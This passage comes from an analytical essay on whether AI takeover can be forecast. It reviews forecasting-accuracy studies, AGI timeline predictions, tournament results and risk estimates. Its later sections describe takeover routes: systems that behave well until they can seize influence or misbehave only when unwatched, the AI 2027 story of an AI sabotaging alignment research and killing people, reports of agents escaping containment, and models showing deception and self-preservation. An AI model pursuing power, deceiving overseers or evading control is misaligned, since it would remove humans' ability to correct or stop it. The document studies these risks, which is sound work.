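Despite these problems, studies of old technology forecasts agree on a few things. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared American predictions from that period with what followed. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true, and specialists in a field predicted no better than anyone else. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. A takeover would be an effect of AI, so forecasters who predicted AI's abilities well might still predict a takeover badly.

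In 1967, Herman Kahn, a physicist who wrote scenarios of nuclear war, and Anthony Wiener published a list of a hundred innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of them good and timely. If "very likely" meant 80% or more, Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. But about 80% of their forecasts on computers and communication were correct. Albright explains that computers were already getting steadily better and cheaper by 1967, so a forecaster could extend the trend.

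In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) collected 81 forecasts from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, some of them from a novel, and asked ten senior US Army scientists to grade their accuracy. The average score was 0.76 out of 1. Forecasts about gathering and processing information scored higher (0.87) than those about weapons, armour and vehicles (0.65).

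These marks are generous. Kott and Perconti removed the forecasters' hedges, treating a statement that something might be possible as a statement that it would exist. They counted a technology if any advanced country had a tested prototype, even if no one used it. The study also doesn't count important technologies that the forecasters failed to foresee, so a forecaster could miss the weapon that decides a war and still get full marks. Kott and Perconti call this omission perhaps the study's most profound limitation.

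By contrast, they report that Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that only 14% of forecasts looking more than ten years ahead were successful, compared with 38–39% for shorter periods. Much of the difference between 14% and 76% comes from the grading. Suppose someone in 1995 forecast a technology for 2020 and it appeared in 2005. Kott and Perconti would call the forecast entirely true because the technology existed by 2020. Fye and colleagues would have marked it wrong because they allowed an error of 30% of the forecast period, here seven and a half years either way.

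| Study | Forecasts | What counted as success | Share correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wise | American predictions, 1890–1940 | Fulfilled, or on the way | Under half |
| Albright | 100 innovations, forecast in 1967 for 2000 | A panel judged them good and timely | Under half; computers and communication about 80% |
| Fye and colleagues | Technology forecasts over more than ten years | Happened close to the stated year | 14% |
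| Kott and Perconti | 81 military technologies, forecast in the 1990s for 2020 | Existed by 2020 | 76% on average |

People are therefore much better at predicting what will exist in a few decades than when it will arrive. Fye and colleagues found that experts' forecasts came true most often in the end, while forecasts from quantitative methods, such as extending a trend, had the most accurate dates. The timing errors had no consistent direction, so a reader can't correct an old forecast by adding a few years.

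### Early dates for thinking machines

People have been predicting when human-level AI will arrive since the early days of computing. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing expected that by 2000 a machine would fool 30% of judges into thinking it was a person. In 1965 the economist Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. The same year, the statistician I. J. Good wrote that people would more likely than not build an "ultraintelligent machine" in the twentieth century. He thought it would be the last invention humanity needed to make, provided it was docile enough to explain how to keep it under control.

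In 1993, the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and that the human era would end soon after it did. The futurist Ray Kurzweil has consistently predicted that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029.

Simon's and Good's dates passed without such a machine. Vinge's period has four years left, and if Lifland and colleagues are right about 2027, Vinge will have been right about the date too. That would be weaker evidence of his skill than if he had been picked in advance, because so many people have named dates over so many decades that someone was bound to be close.

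In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) tried to examine all such forecasts together, using a database of 257 predictions about AI. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, and Armstrong reduced each date to a single year. The dates were often fifty years apart. They found little support for the popular theory that researchers predict AI just in time to save them from their own deaths, since only 12 of the 55 testable predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death. There was more support for the joke that AI is always about twenty years away. About a third of the predictions labelled "expert" put AI 16 to 25 years in the future, as did 13 of the 33 labelled "non-expert".

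Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts' predictions looked just like those of non-experts and like 15 old predictions that had already failed. The comparison with failed predictions is weaker evidence than it seems, because any collection of them will consist mostly of predictions with short timelines. A prediction could only have failed by 2012 if its date had passed by then, so a 1970 prediction that AI would take a century could not be among the 15.

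The comparison between experts and non-experts rested on a mistake. Katja Grace's *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* (AI Impacts, 2016) points out that the database had no column for expertise. It had a column for how people arrived at their predictions, where "expert authority" meant that a prediction relied on expert intuition with no further argument. Armstrong and Sotala had taken the label to mean that the predictor was an expert. As a result, Good, Kurzweil and several others appeared in both groups. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (2016), Sotala accepted the correction and noted that Grace could find the error only because the data were public.

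Armstrong sorted the predictions again by the predictors' actual work. Researchers who were trying to build AGI put human-level AI 10 to 25 years away in 54% of cases, futurists in 47%, other AI researchers in 27% and everyone else in 13%. The groups differed, but the data are very sparse.

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned set of 65 predictions, with duplicates and doubtful entries removed. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers, 2051 for other AI researchers and 2101 for people outside both the field and futurism. The safety leaders and LEAP experts surveyed in 2026 gave medians of 2033 and 2050, so the split between enthusiasts and the wider field has lasted for years. In the cleaned data, public statements tend to give dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting news are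 keener to announce it.

Even with the correction, the data show how the groups' forecasts differ but almost nothing about which group is more accurate, because most of the predicted dates had not arrived when researchers compared the groups. AGI researchers may expect AI sooner because they know more or, as AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* suggests, because optimists choose to work on it. In a later paper on five famous predictions, including those of the 1956 Dartmouth conference and Kurzweil, Armstrong and two co-authors found experts generally overconfident and models better than expert judgement.

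Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished progress that needs only work and money from progress that needs a new idea, and the correction doesn't affect this distinction. People can estimate fairly well how long the first kind will take, but nobody knows when a new idea will come. Some forecasts in the database assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. Armstrong and Sotala objected that this assumption holds only if AI needs no new ideas, which the forecasters often hadn't shown.

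### Bombs, borders and takeover

The nuclear forecasts make it hard to maintain the doubters' strongest claim, that nobody can foresee anything in world politics 25 years ahead. But the conditions that helped the nuclear experts are mostly absent for an AI takeover. Those experts could study several countries that had built bombs and others that had tried and stopped. They also agreed on what a weapons programme needs, and those needs changed little between 1988 and 2022. Takeover forecasters have no past case to study, and specialists disagree about whether the main cause, an AI that seeks power and can escape control, will ever exist. According to Armstrong and Sotala, experts do badly on tasks that are unique, give no feedback and leave experts disagreeing about what they are looking at.

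Some parts of the problem, such as computing power, grow steadily, and the technology studies suggest that people can forecast these better than most things. Whether control of AI would fail is more like the questions about borders, where many different routes lead to the outcome. The border experts had many past secessions and wars to learn from, but after 25 years their forecasts had proved no more accurate than those of educated non-specialists.

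## Whether skill at forecasting AI progress carries over to takeover

The XPT of 2022 is a more direct test than forecasts about nuclear weapons and borders, because some of its questions were about AI and had deadlines a few years away. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had resolved, and the organisers published the scores in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

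Both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Three questions were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (understanding long texts). Another was about when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

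| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% | |

Treated as a single surprise, the four results favour the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by perhaps somewhere between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1. Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65 to 1, but that would be right only if the results were independent. They are far from independent, because the same language models got better at everything at once, and anyone who didn't expect that was likely to miss all four.

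Green technology, unlike AI, progressed more slowly than forecast. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with median forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts had expected more progress than the superforecasters in both fields, so they were more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better result on AI may therefore be partly due to enthusiasm for their own subject.

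The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions. Both easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but individual forecasters didn't beat two mechanical rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. Many of the questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly, which favored the rules. Taking the median of many people's forecasts made them much more accurate, but not enough to beat the trend rule.

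### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The organisers had hoped to use the short-run scores to tell whose long-run forecasts to trust. They sorted the participants into four groups by accuracy and compared each group's beliefs about the risks up to 2100. The correlations between accuracy and belief were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

This is weak evidence that no relationship exists. Only a handful of the 38 questions were about AI, and a few dozen questions measure skill poorly. Suppose the true correlation between skill and belief about AI risk is 0.3, and that skill accounts for a quarter of the variation in scores and luck for the rest. The expected correlation in the data is then 0.3 × √0.25 = 0.15, which is about the smallest correlation distinguishable from chance with 169 participants.

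Other results from the tournament count slightly against the worried participants. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that the people most worried about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried everyone else was. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when nobody can soon prove them wrong. A more innocent explanation is that the worried participants expect danger only from much more powerful AI, and so gave ordinary short-run forecasts and alarming long-run ones. Either way, they can't claim to have predicted the surge in AI after 2022.

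The organisers also scored participants on how well they predicted one another's forecasts. Hadshar reports that the most accurate fifth at this gave much lower probabilities of extinction from AI by 2100. The medians were 0.088% among superforecasters and 0.24% among experts, compared with 0.38% and 3% for the full groups. But that fifth included only five experts, and the superforecasters' advantage came from predicting other superforecasters, a small community whose members have often discussed forecasts with each other.

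*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, recommends frequent forecasting tournaments on AI milestones 6 to 24 months away, because nobody can measure forecasters' calibration on AGI itself. It concedes that using track records from these tournaments to judge much longer-range forecasts is still an open problem.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

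A more worried group has also had its short-run forecasts checked. The newsletter AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people about AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as extinction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that their median forecasts for benchmarks were mostly good, and in one case too high. They did worse on AI's wider effects, expecting about half the revenue that AI companies earned and three times as much public concern as there turned out to be. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

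In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' forecasts with actual AI progress over the 18 months to October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Only the leaders of AI companies tended to be too optimistic, and Todd thinks that anyone who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have forecast well.

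He was on the LEAP panel and also scores his own forecasts. In August 2025 he predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. That was higher than most of the panel expected. AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026, a level he had not expected until about 2030. AI Digest's respondents had predicted the 2025 score almost exactly.

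| Forecast | Who made it | Median forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score, end of 2025 | AI Digest's 421 respondents | 40% | 40.7% |
| Share of real software faults fixed (SWE-bench Verified), end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | 88% | 80.9% |
| Score on hacking-competition tasks (Cybench), end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
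| Americans naming technology as the country's main problem, 2025 | AI Digest's respondents | 2% | About 0.6% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves an open mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | Over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The last forecast was about 28 years too late. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI's solution to one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Other groups' forecasts were closer but still too late. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert in 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help substantially, by 2040. Spread evenly over fifteen years, that is 4 percentage points a year. Todd had given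 a 7% chance of a solution by the end of 2027.

The LEAP panel's forecasts for AI's time horizon on software tasks, at an 80% success rate, went out of date even faster. When the Forecasting Research Institute opened the survey on 20 April 2026, the figure was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. According to Todd, AI had reached three hours before the end of April.

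Some forecasts were about right or predicted progress too early. Most forecasters, Todd included, correctly expected that AI would not yet have had large effects on economic output or employment. AI Digest's respondents overestimated progress on software faults, and the scenario *AI 2027* predicted faster progress than occurred. An anonymous scorecard, AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), had settled five prominent predictions by September 2026 and marked four as missed, including Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. This doesn't really contradict Todd's verdict on company leaders, because a prediction that comes true a year late is a miss on the scorecard but only a small error in the date for Todd. Both assessments also cover only selected predictions, and Todd has long argued that AGI may come soon.

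### Why the forecasts were too low

One reason Todd gives for his errors is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody could be sure whether the faster trend would last. He often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. The XPT's trend rule might have done no better, since anyone using it would also have had to choose a trend.

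He also misread how benchmark scores grow. If a score doubles every four months, it rises from 2% to 64% in twenty months. Someone who sees only the first rise, from 2% to 4%, can easily assume the score will keep gaining two points every four months, and would expect it to reach 12% in that time.

Todd had expected a wide gap in mathematics between solving hard problems with known answers and producing new ideas. Many people who thought about AI expected the same, which was reasonable until AI began solving open problems.

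Revenue forecasts went wrong for simpler reasons. AI Digest had given respondents a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was several months old, and many of them doubled or tripled it. The real starting figure was about $6.4 billion, and revenue grew 4.8-fold. On hacking tasks, some respondents had expected companies to avoid publishing high scores for fear of scrutiny.

Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, calls AI a "forecasting anomaly" because the best forecasters have underestimated it every year with methods that work well on other subjects. He adds that some experts don't think there is a problem to explain. In support of their view, a single surprise about AI can make many forecasts wrong at once, so a long list of misses can look worse than it is. But if each year brings one independent surprise, a well-calibrated crowd should be too low four years in a row only about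 one time in sixteen. The time horizon soon overtook the 2026 forecasts, which suggests that forecasters had still not corrected enough.

### AI forecasters

AI systems now forecast too. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) describes such a system as an ordinary leading model inside a program that guides it through a long research process.

He asked one system for the probability that the rate of colds in America would halve by 2040. It consulted 212 sources and gave 7%, which took five minutes and cost $8. A rival company's system gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5–10%.

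The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on the same kinds of question. In July 2026, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions from prediction markets. These questions often concern one-off events, so answering them takes more judgement than looking up data.

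The institute acknowledges a weakness in the comparison. It last collected superforecasters' answers in 2024 and relies on a statistical adjustment to compare them with newer systems. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AIs are being compared with people who last took part two years ago. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. Live contests avoid this problem. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. De Neufville, who works with one of the companies that build such systems, had written a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

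People also underestimated how quickly AI would catch up with superforecasters. *How well can large language models predict the future*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported in October 2025 that superforecasters were still ahead. Nate Silver had recently predicted that AI would need 10 to 15 years to catch up, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one or two, but it took about nine months.

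Yet both AI and human forecasters have underestimated AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, the best forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. Their skill at forecasting elections and prices evidently didn't prevent this error.

AI systems have also been weaker at conditional forecasts, such as the chance of a takeover if capable AI arrives. About a year before Alexander wrote, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the systems of the time did significantly worse on such questions. The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game, to study forecasts of what a particular change would cause. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and play it again, which lets them observe outcomes they could never observe in the real world.

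### From progress to takeover

Superforecasters were very wrong about AI progress, which could mean that they are also wrong about takeover. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson makes a careful version of this argument in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026). He writes that twenty years ago, sceptics said a takeover would come only after obvious warning signs, such as AI agents breaking out of containment to hack websites, or AI solving Millennium Prize Problems. Both have now happened, and he has little patience with people who respond by naming a new sign to wait for.

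These signs support different conclusions. Solving a famous problem shows that AI is becoming very capable, whereas breaking out of containment is also evidence about whether people can control it. The risk of takeover depends on both:

P(takeover) = P(capable AI) × P(takeover given capable AI).

This assumes that only capable AI could take over. The same equation works for extinction, which is what the XPT's participants forecast.

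The superforecasters' errors on benchmarks bear most directly on their estimate of the chance of capable AI. Correcting that estimate can raise their overall probability only so far, because the chance can't exceed 100%. To get from their 0.38% to the experts' 3% this way, they would have to multiply the chance of capable AI by 7.9, which is possible only if their original estimate of it was below about 13%.

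By one measure, the superforecasters were right at that limit. In the survey after the tournament, their median forecast for AGI by 2070 (roughly, AI that can replace human labour) was 13%. But Hadshar reports that in the tournament itself, the median superforecaster gave a 75% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2100 that AGI existed. Someone who starts at 75% and becomes certain of AGI should raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.38% to only 0.51%. The 75% figure fits the extinction forecast better, since both ran to 2100.

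In a survey, the organisers also asked participants directly what they would think if AGI arrived by 2070. The table gives medians for respondents to that survey, so the overall risks differ slightly from those for the whole tournament. "Transformative AI" here means that world output in some year exceeds its previous peak by more than 15%.

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
| --- | --- | --- |
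| AGI by 2070 | 13% | 20% |
| Extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Product of the two | 0.13% | 1.2% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 15% |
| Extinction by 2100 if transformative AI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 3% |
| Product of the two | 0.04% | 0.45% |
| Extinction from AI by 2100, overall | 0.225% | 2% |

The experts' estimate of the overall risk was about nine times the superforecasters'. The experts thought AGI was one and a half times as likely, and extinction six times as likely if AGI arrived, so most of the disagreement was about what would happen after AGI. A superforecaster who had become certain in 2022 that AGI would arrive by 2070 would have put the risk at 1%, still well below the experts' figure.

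The split looks different for transformative AI, where the experts' probability of arrival was four times the other group's and their probability of extinction afterwards was three times as high. But these estimates account for only about a fifth of either group's overall risk, while those for AGI by 2070 account for nearly three-fifths, so the AGI figures are a better guide to what the participants had in mind. Both calculations are approximate, because multiplying medians may not give the median overall risk and only 23 AI experts answered.

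In the 2023 debate, both sides put the chance of powerful AI by 2100 at around 90%, so that chance explained none of the gap between their risk estimates. The sceptics put the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12%, and the worried group put it at 20%. These figures imply that, if powerful AI came, the sceptics saw about a 0.13% chance of catastrophe and the worried group about 23%. A benchmark result could not close this gap by convincing the sceptics that powerful AI will exist, because they already thought it likely.

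### How faster arrival could raise the risk

AGI in 2027 would leave much less time to prepare than AGI in 2069, but the calculation so far uses the same level of danger whenever capable AI arrives. The LEAP experts' median estimate of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 was five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. A forecaster who correctly judged how dangerous AI would be for each arrival date may therefore still have underestimated the overall danger by expecting progress to be too slow.

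Suppose a forecaster holds the following views (the numbers are invented). Unexpected AI progress then persuades them that capable AI will come early.

| Capable AI arrives | Takeover risk if it does | Chance of arrival, before | Chance of arrival, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| By 2035 | 6% | 5% | 60% |
| 2036–2070 | 1% | 25% | 25% |
| 2071–2100 | 0.2% | 40% | 10% |
| Not this century | 0% | 30% | 5% |
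| **Total takeover risk** | | **0.63%** | **3.9%** |

The chance of capable AI this century rises only from 70% to 95%, but the risk of takeover rises sixfold, even though the forecaster has not changed any number in the risk column. Someone who compared only the 70% and 95% totals would conclude that the surprise should hardly matter.

How much this applies to the XPT's superforecasters depends on how strongly they thought the risk varied with the date, which the published figures don't show. If their 0.38% described a world with slow AI progress, and the LEAP experts' fivefold increase also applied to extinction, their figure for rapid progress would be 1.9%. That would be a big change for policymakers, but 1.9% is still far below the estimate of the worried group of 2023, so this argument resolves only part of the dispute.

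A mistaken assumption could distort both forecasts of AI progress and estimates of takeover risk. Sceptics expected people and companies to adopt AI slowly, and relied on this when they estimated a low risk of takeover. AI revenue has grown much faster than forecasters expected, which is evidence against slow adoption, but the lack of large effects on output and employment suggests that most of the economy still adapts slowly. Takeover forecasts deserve less confidence when they rest on assumptions that the evidence has undermined.

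Other parts of the takeover question depend on politics, where success at forecasting AI has helped less. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews predictions that Daniel Kokotajlo published in 2021. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would develop into agents, but also expected a great surge of AI propaganda and an internet divided into ideological camps, neither of which came about as he described. Nardo argues that extending a trend line works for AI's abilities but often fails for politics. Whether people keep control of capable AI will depend partly on how the public reacts to early accidents and on whether the United States and China negotiate or race, and forecasters have no comparable trend to extend for either.

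## Whether anyone can foresee how a takeover would happen

There is no trend to extrapolate, so people who want to know how a takeover would happen usually ask who or what might seek power, what would normally prevent it, and how that safeguard could fail. Researchers have proposed four main routes, and each would produce different warning signs.

### Four routes and what people would see beforehand

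In the most famous takeover scenario, a single AI system with goals hostile to human interests quickly becomes far more capable, perhaps by improving itself, and takes control before anyone can organise a defence.

Any warning of a takeover would probably come from testing AI systems for the abilities they would need. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists those in that year's International AI Safety Report: planning over long periods without help, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. According to the safety report, existing systems could not yet cause a loss of control. The OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face later in 2026 showed that AI could already do some of these things, though they hid their actions badly.

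These signs are hard to interpret because some of the abilities are ways of avoiding detection. A system that passes a test for deception may be honest or very good at deception. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* reports that researchers have seen signs of deception, self-preservation and self-copying in advanced models, and that experts have no clear consensus on which abilities could lead to a loss of control.

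A takeover could also come from many systems that spread slowly. Companies train AI by rewarding good results, and a system whose goal is influence will produce good results for as long as they increase its influence. Such systems could run parts of banks, ministries and armies for years without causing trouble. They might turn against people only when good behaviour no longer increased their influence, for example during a war or a financial crash, and by then nobody could manage without them.

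Before that, people would probably notice small failures, such as an agent that gives itself more access than its task requires. Developers would try to train this behaviour away. If reported failures then became rare, it could mean either that the training had worked or that the systems had learned to misbehave only when nobody was watching.

On the third route, companies and governments hand control to AI one job at a time, without anyone seizing it, because AI does the work better or more cheaply. Rulers and employers have always needed people as workers, soldiers and taxpayers, which has given people some influence over them. People would lose that influence as AI took over those roles. Since 2025, many researchers have called this process gradual disempowerment. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, the RAND researcher Benjamin Boudreaux compares it to climate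 change, a "slow-moving catastrophe" made up of small harms that get worse over time.

This route would leave the most public evidence. Anyone could track the share of national income that goes to wages, or count the official decisions that a person can still reverse. But the wage share could also fall in a rich society that kept firm control of its machines. Mowshowitz expects people to gradually lose the ability to change course, so even a careful observer might recognise the point of no return only after passing it.

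The last route starts with a small group of people using AI to seize power. A coup normally needs thousands of soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many have failed because some of them refused. With obedient and very capable AI, the group would need far fewer helpers. The AI Futures Project argued in October 2025 that the heads of AI companies would be well placed to seize power this way. Under the definition used here, this becomes an AI takeover only if the systems later stop obeying the group. The signs would include secret instructions in a model and a few executives having sole access to the strongest systems. Most of this would happen inside a company, where only employees could see it.

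### What surveys say about the routes

In August 2020, three researchers sent an online survey to 135 people who worked on AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Respondents had to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, then divide the probability among five explanations and a category for anything else. The explanations were a hostile superintelligence, influence-seeking systems, systems that pursue easily measured goals instead of what people care about, a war that AI made worse, and deliberate misuse.

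The medians were 10% to 12.5% for each of the five explanations and 20% for "other scenarios". Despite the similar medians, individual respondents did not generally think the five were about equally likely. For every scenario, at least one person gave 70% or more, and 89% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least two scenarios.

The specialists of 2020 agreed more about the general danger than about the form it would take. The first three explanations all involve misaligned AI, and the median respondent gave them 50% in total, but their separate medians add up to no more than 37.5%. This can happen when people favour different explanations. If three people each give 40% to a different explanation and 5% to each of the other two, every explanation has a median of 5%, yet each person's total is 50%.

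They also had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (random guesses) to 6 (as certain as the odds of a fair die). Since entering the field, 69% had lowered their estimate for the superintelligence scenario. The high figure for "other scenarios" is the most discouraging result for anyone hoping to foresee the route. The typical respondent was shown the best-known possibilities and still gave more weight to something off the list than to any one item on it.

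Newer surveys ask about nearer and smaller disasters. The 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* gave each of 24 risks a probability of catastrophe between 2025 and 2030. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), they put AI with dangerous abilities, such as deception and hacking, highest at 21.5%, and gave 18 of the 24 risks at least 10%. The risks clearly overlap, because a cyberattack by a deceptive AI would belong under several headings. Treating those 18 as independent would therefore overstate the chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, putting it at 85% or more (1 − 0.9^18). A loss of more than $100 billion also counted as a catastrophe, so most of the events the experts had in mind would fall far short of a takeover.

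*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave more than 10% to only five risks if companies and governments took practical precautions. One of the five was the centralisation of power, the survey's nearest equivalent to a small group seizing control.

The Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel in 2026 what would cause an AI disaster that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The panel most often chose infrastructure errors and cyberattacks, followed by military systems, transport accidents and deliberate use of AI as a weapon. The median expert gave a 50% chance that such a disaster, if it happens, comes by 2035, and a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these by the experts' 62% chance of a disaster by 2050 gives overall chances of about 31% by 2035 and 16% by 2031.

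Most of those causes are accidents or attacks by people. A blackout caused by faulty AI software would frighten the public, but forecasters would learn little from it about whether AI systems seek power. The disaster that experts consider most likely to come first might therefore be a poor guide to how a takeover would happen.

The panel's median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progress is rapid, two of the eight democracies among today's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the experts expected almost no change in the number of democracies among those economies. They evidently think AI would help rulers who want to escape democratic control, though a country can become authoritarian without any one group controlling the most powerful AI.

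### RAND's search for a route to extinction

In 2025, a three-person team at RAND led by Michael Vermeer tried to work out how AI could kill everyone. Vermeer's Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* describes the study. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, and tried to disprove it. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change, and left aside whether it would want to.

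The team concluded that nuclear war would not cause human extinction, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world, because some people would survive the explosions, the fallout and the failed harvests. Disease was a more plausible threat, but an illness that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, 160 times the XPT's threshold for extinction. The team thought that deliberately designed diseases could in principle come closer to killing everyone, but an AI would also have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave some places habitable, but an AI might make the whole planet uninhabitable if it could arrange the production of much stronger greenhouse gases on a huge scale without being stopped.

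Vermeer's team found that an AI would have to do four things to cause human extinction: adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, persuade people to help it and conceal what it was doing, and keep operating after society had collapsed. Vermeer concludes that this would be immensely difficult and could not happen by accident, but that the idea is not absurd.

The study tests whether extinction is possible, so it gives no probability. It covers only three threats, all already familiar. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that killing everyone would be easy for an AI that had already taken control, because it would be in no hurry and could make people do much of the work. This is a strong objection to treating the survival of remote communities as lasting protection. It also shows how much of RAND's list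 concerns takeover, since an AI that controlled vital infrastructure, had human helpers and could manage without human support would already be very powerful, whether or not it killed anybody.

### The story of AI 2027

RAND examined separate threats, while Kokotajlo and colleagues tried to write a single plausible history in *AI 2027*. They wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then discarded that draft and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

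In episode 50 of AXRP, a podcast about AI risk, Eli Lifland retells the plot of *AI 2027*. The story starts in mid-2025 and follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain. By early 2026, its AI speeds up research on better software by 50%. In early 2027, when AI can do nearly all the company's programming, China steals its best model. The AI then improves itself so quickly that it becomes superintelligent within about a year. Staff find signs that it is sabotaging research meant to keep AI aligned with human goals. Someone resigns and leaks a memo about the sabotage to the *New York Times*. With China only a few months behind, a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.

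In the "race" ending, the committee carries on. The AI designs successors that share its goals, and companies and government departments come to rely on them. From 2028, robots build more robots. America and China agree to end their rivalry by putting a shared AI, meant to serve both countries, on new chips. But both countries' AIs are misaligned, and the shared AI serves those AIs' goals. People still formally approve some decisions, but by 2030 they have hardly any real power. The AIs wait until they can survive on their own, then kill almost everyone with a biological weapon.

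In the "slowdown" ending, the company spends a few months switching to a safer design, and it works. America and China make a similar deal, but this time the American AI is loyal. The authors did not think this was a dependable way out. They tried to write a happy ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months, but could not find political events that would make it believable. Astral Codex Ten predicts that even if AI is aligned, power will by default pass to a few dozen technology bosses and American officials.

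The story therefore combines routes that the 2020 survey treated as alternatives. Misaligned systems spread through institutions that have chosen to depend on them, the killing is sudden, and in the better ending a small group may end up in charge.

A newspaper reader in 2028 would see much the same news in both endings: AI working throughout government, fast economic growth and a deal with China. The crucial difference is in the American AI's goals, and in the story even its makers have no reliable way to check them.

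### The most likely year and the median

The title AI 2027 led many people to think its authors considered superhuman AI more likely than not by the end of 2027. In November 2025 they added a note to the website explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year for its arrival, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

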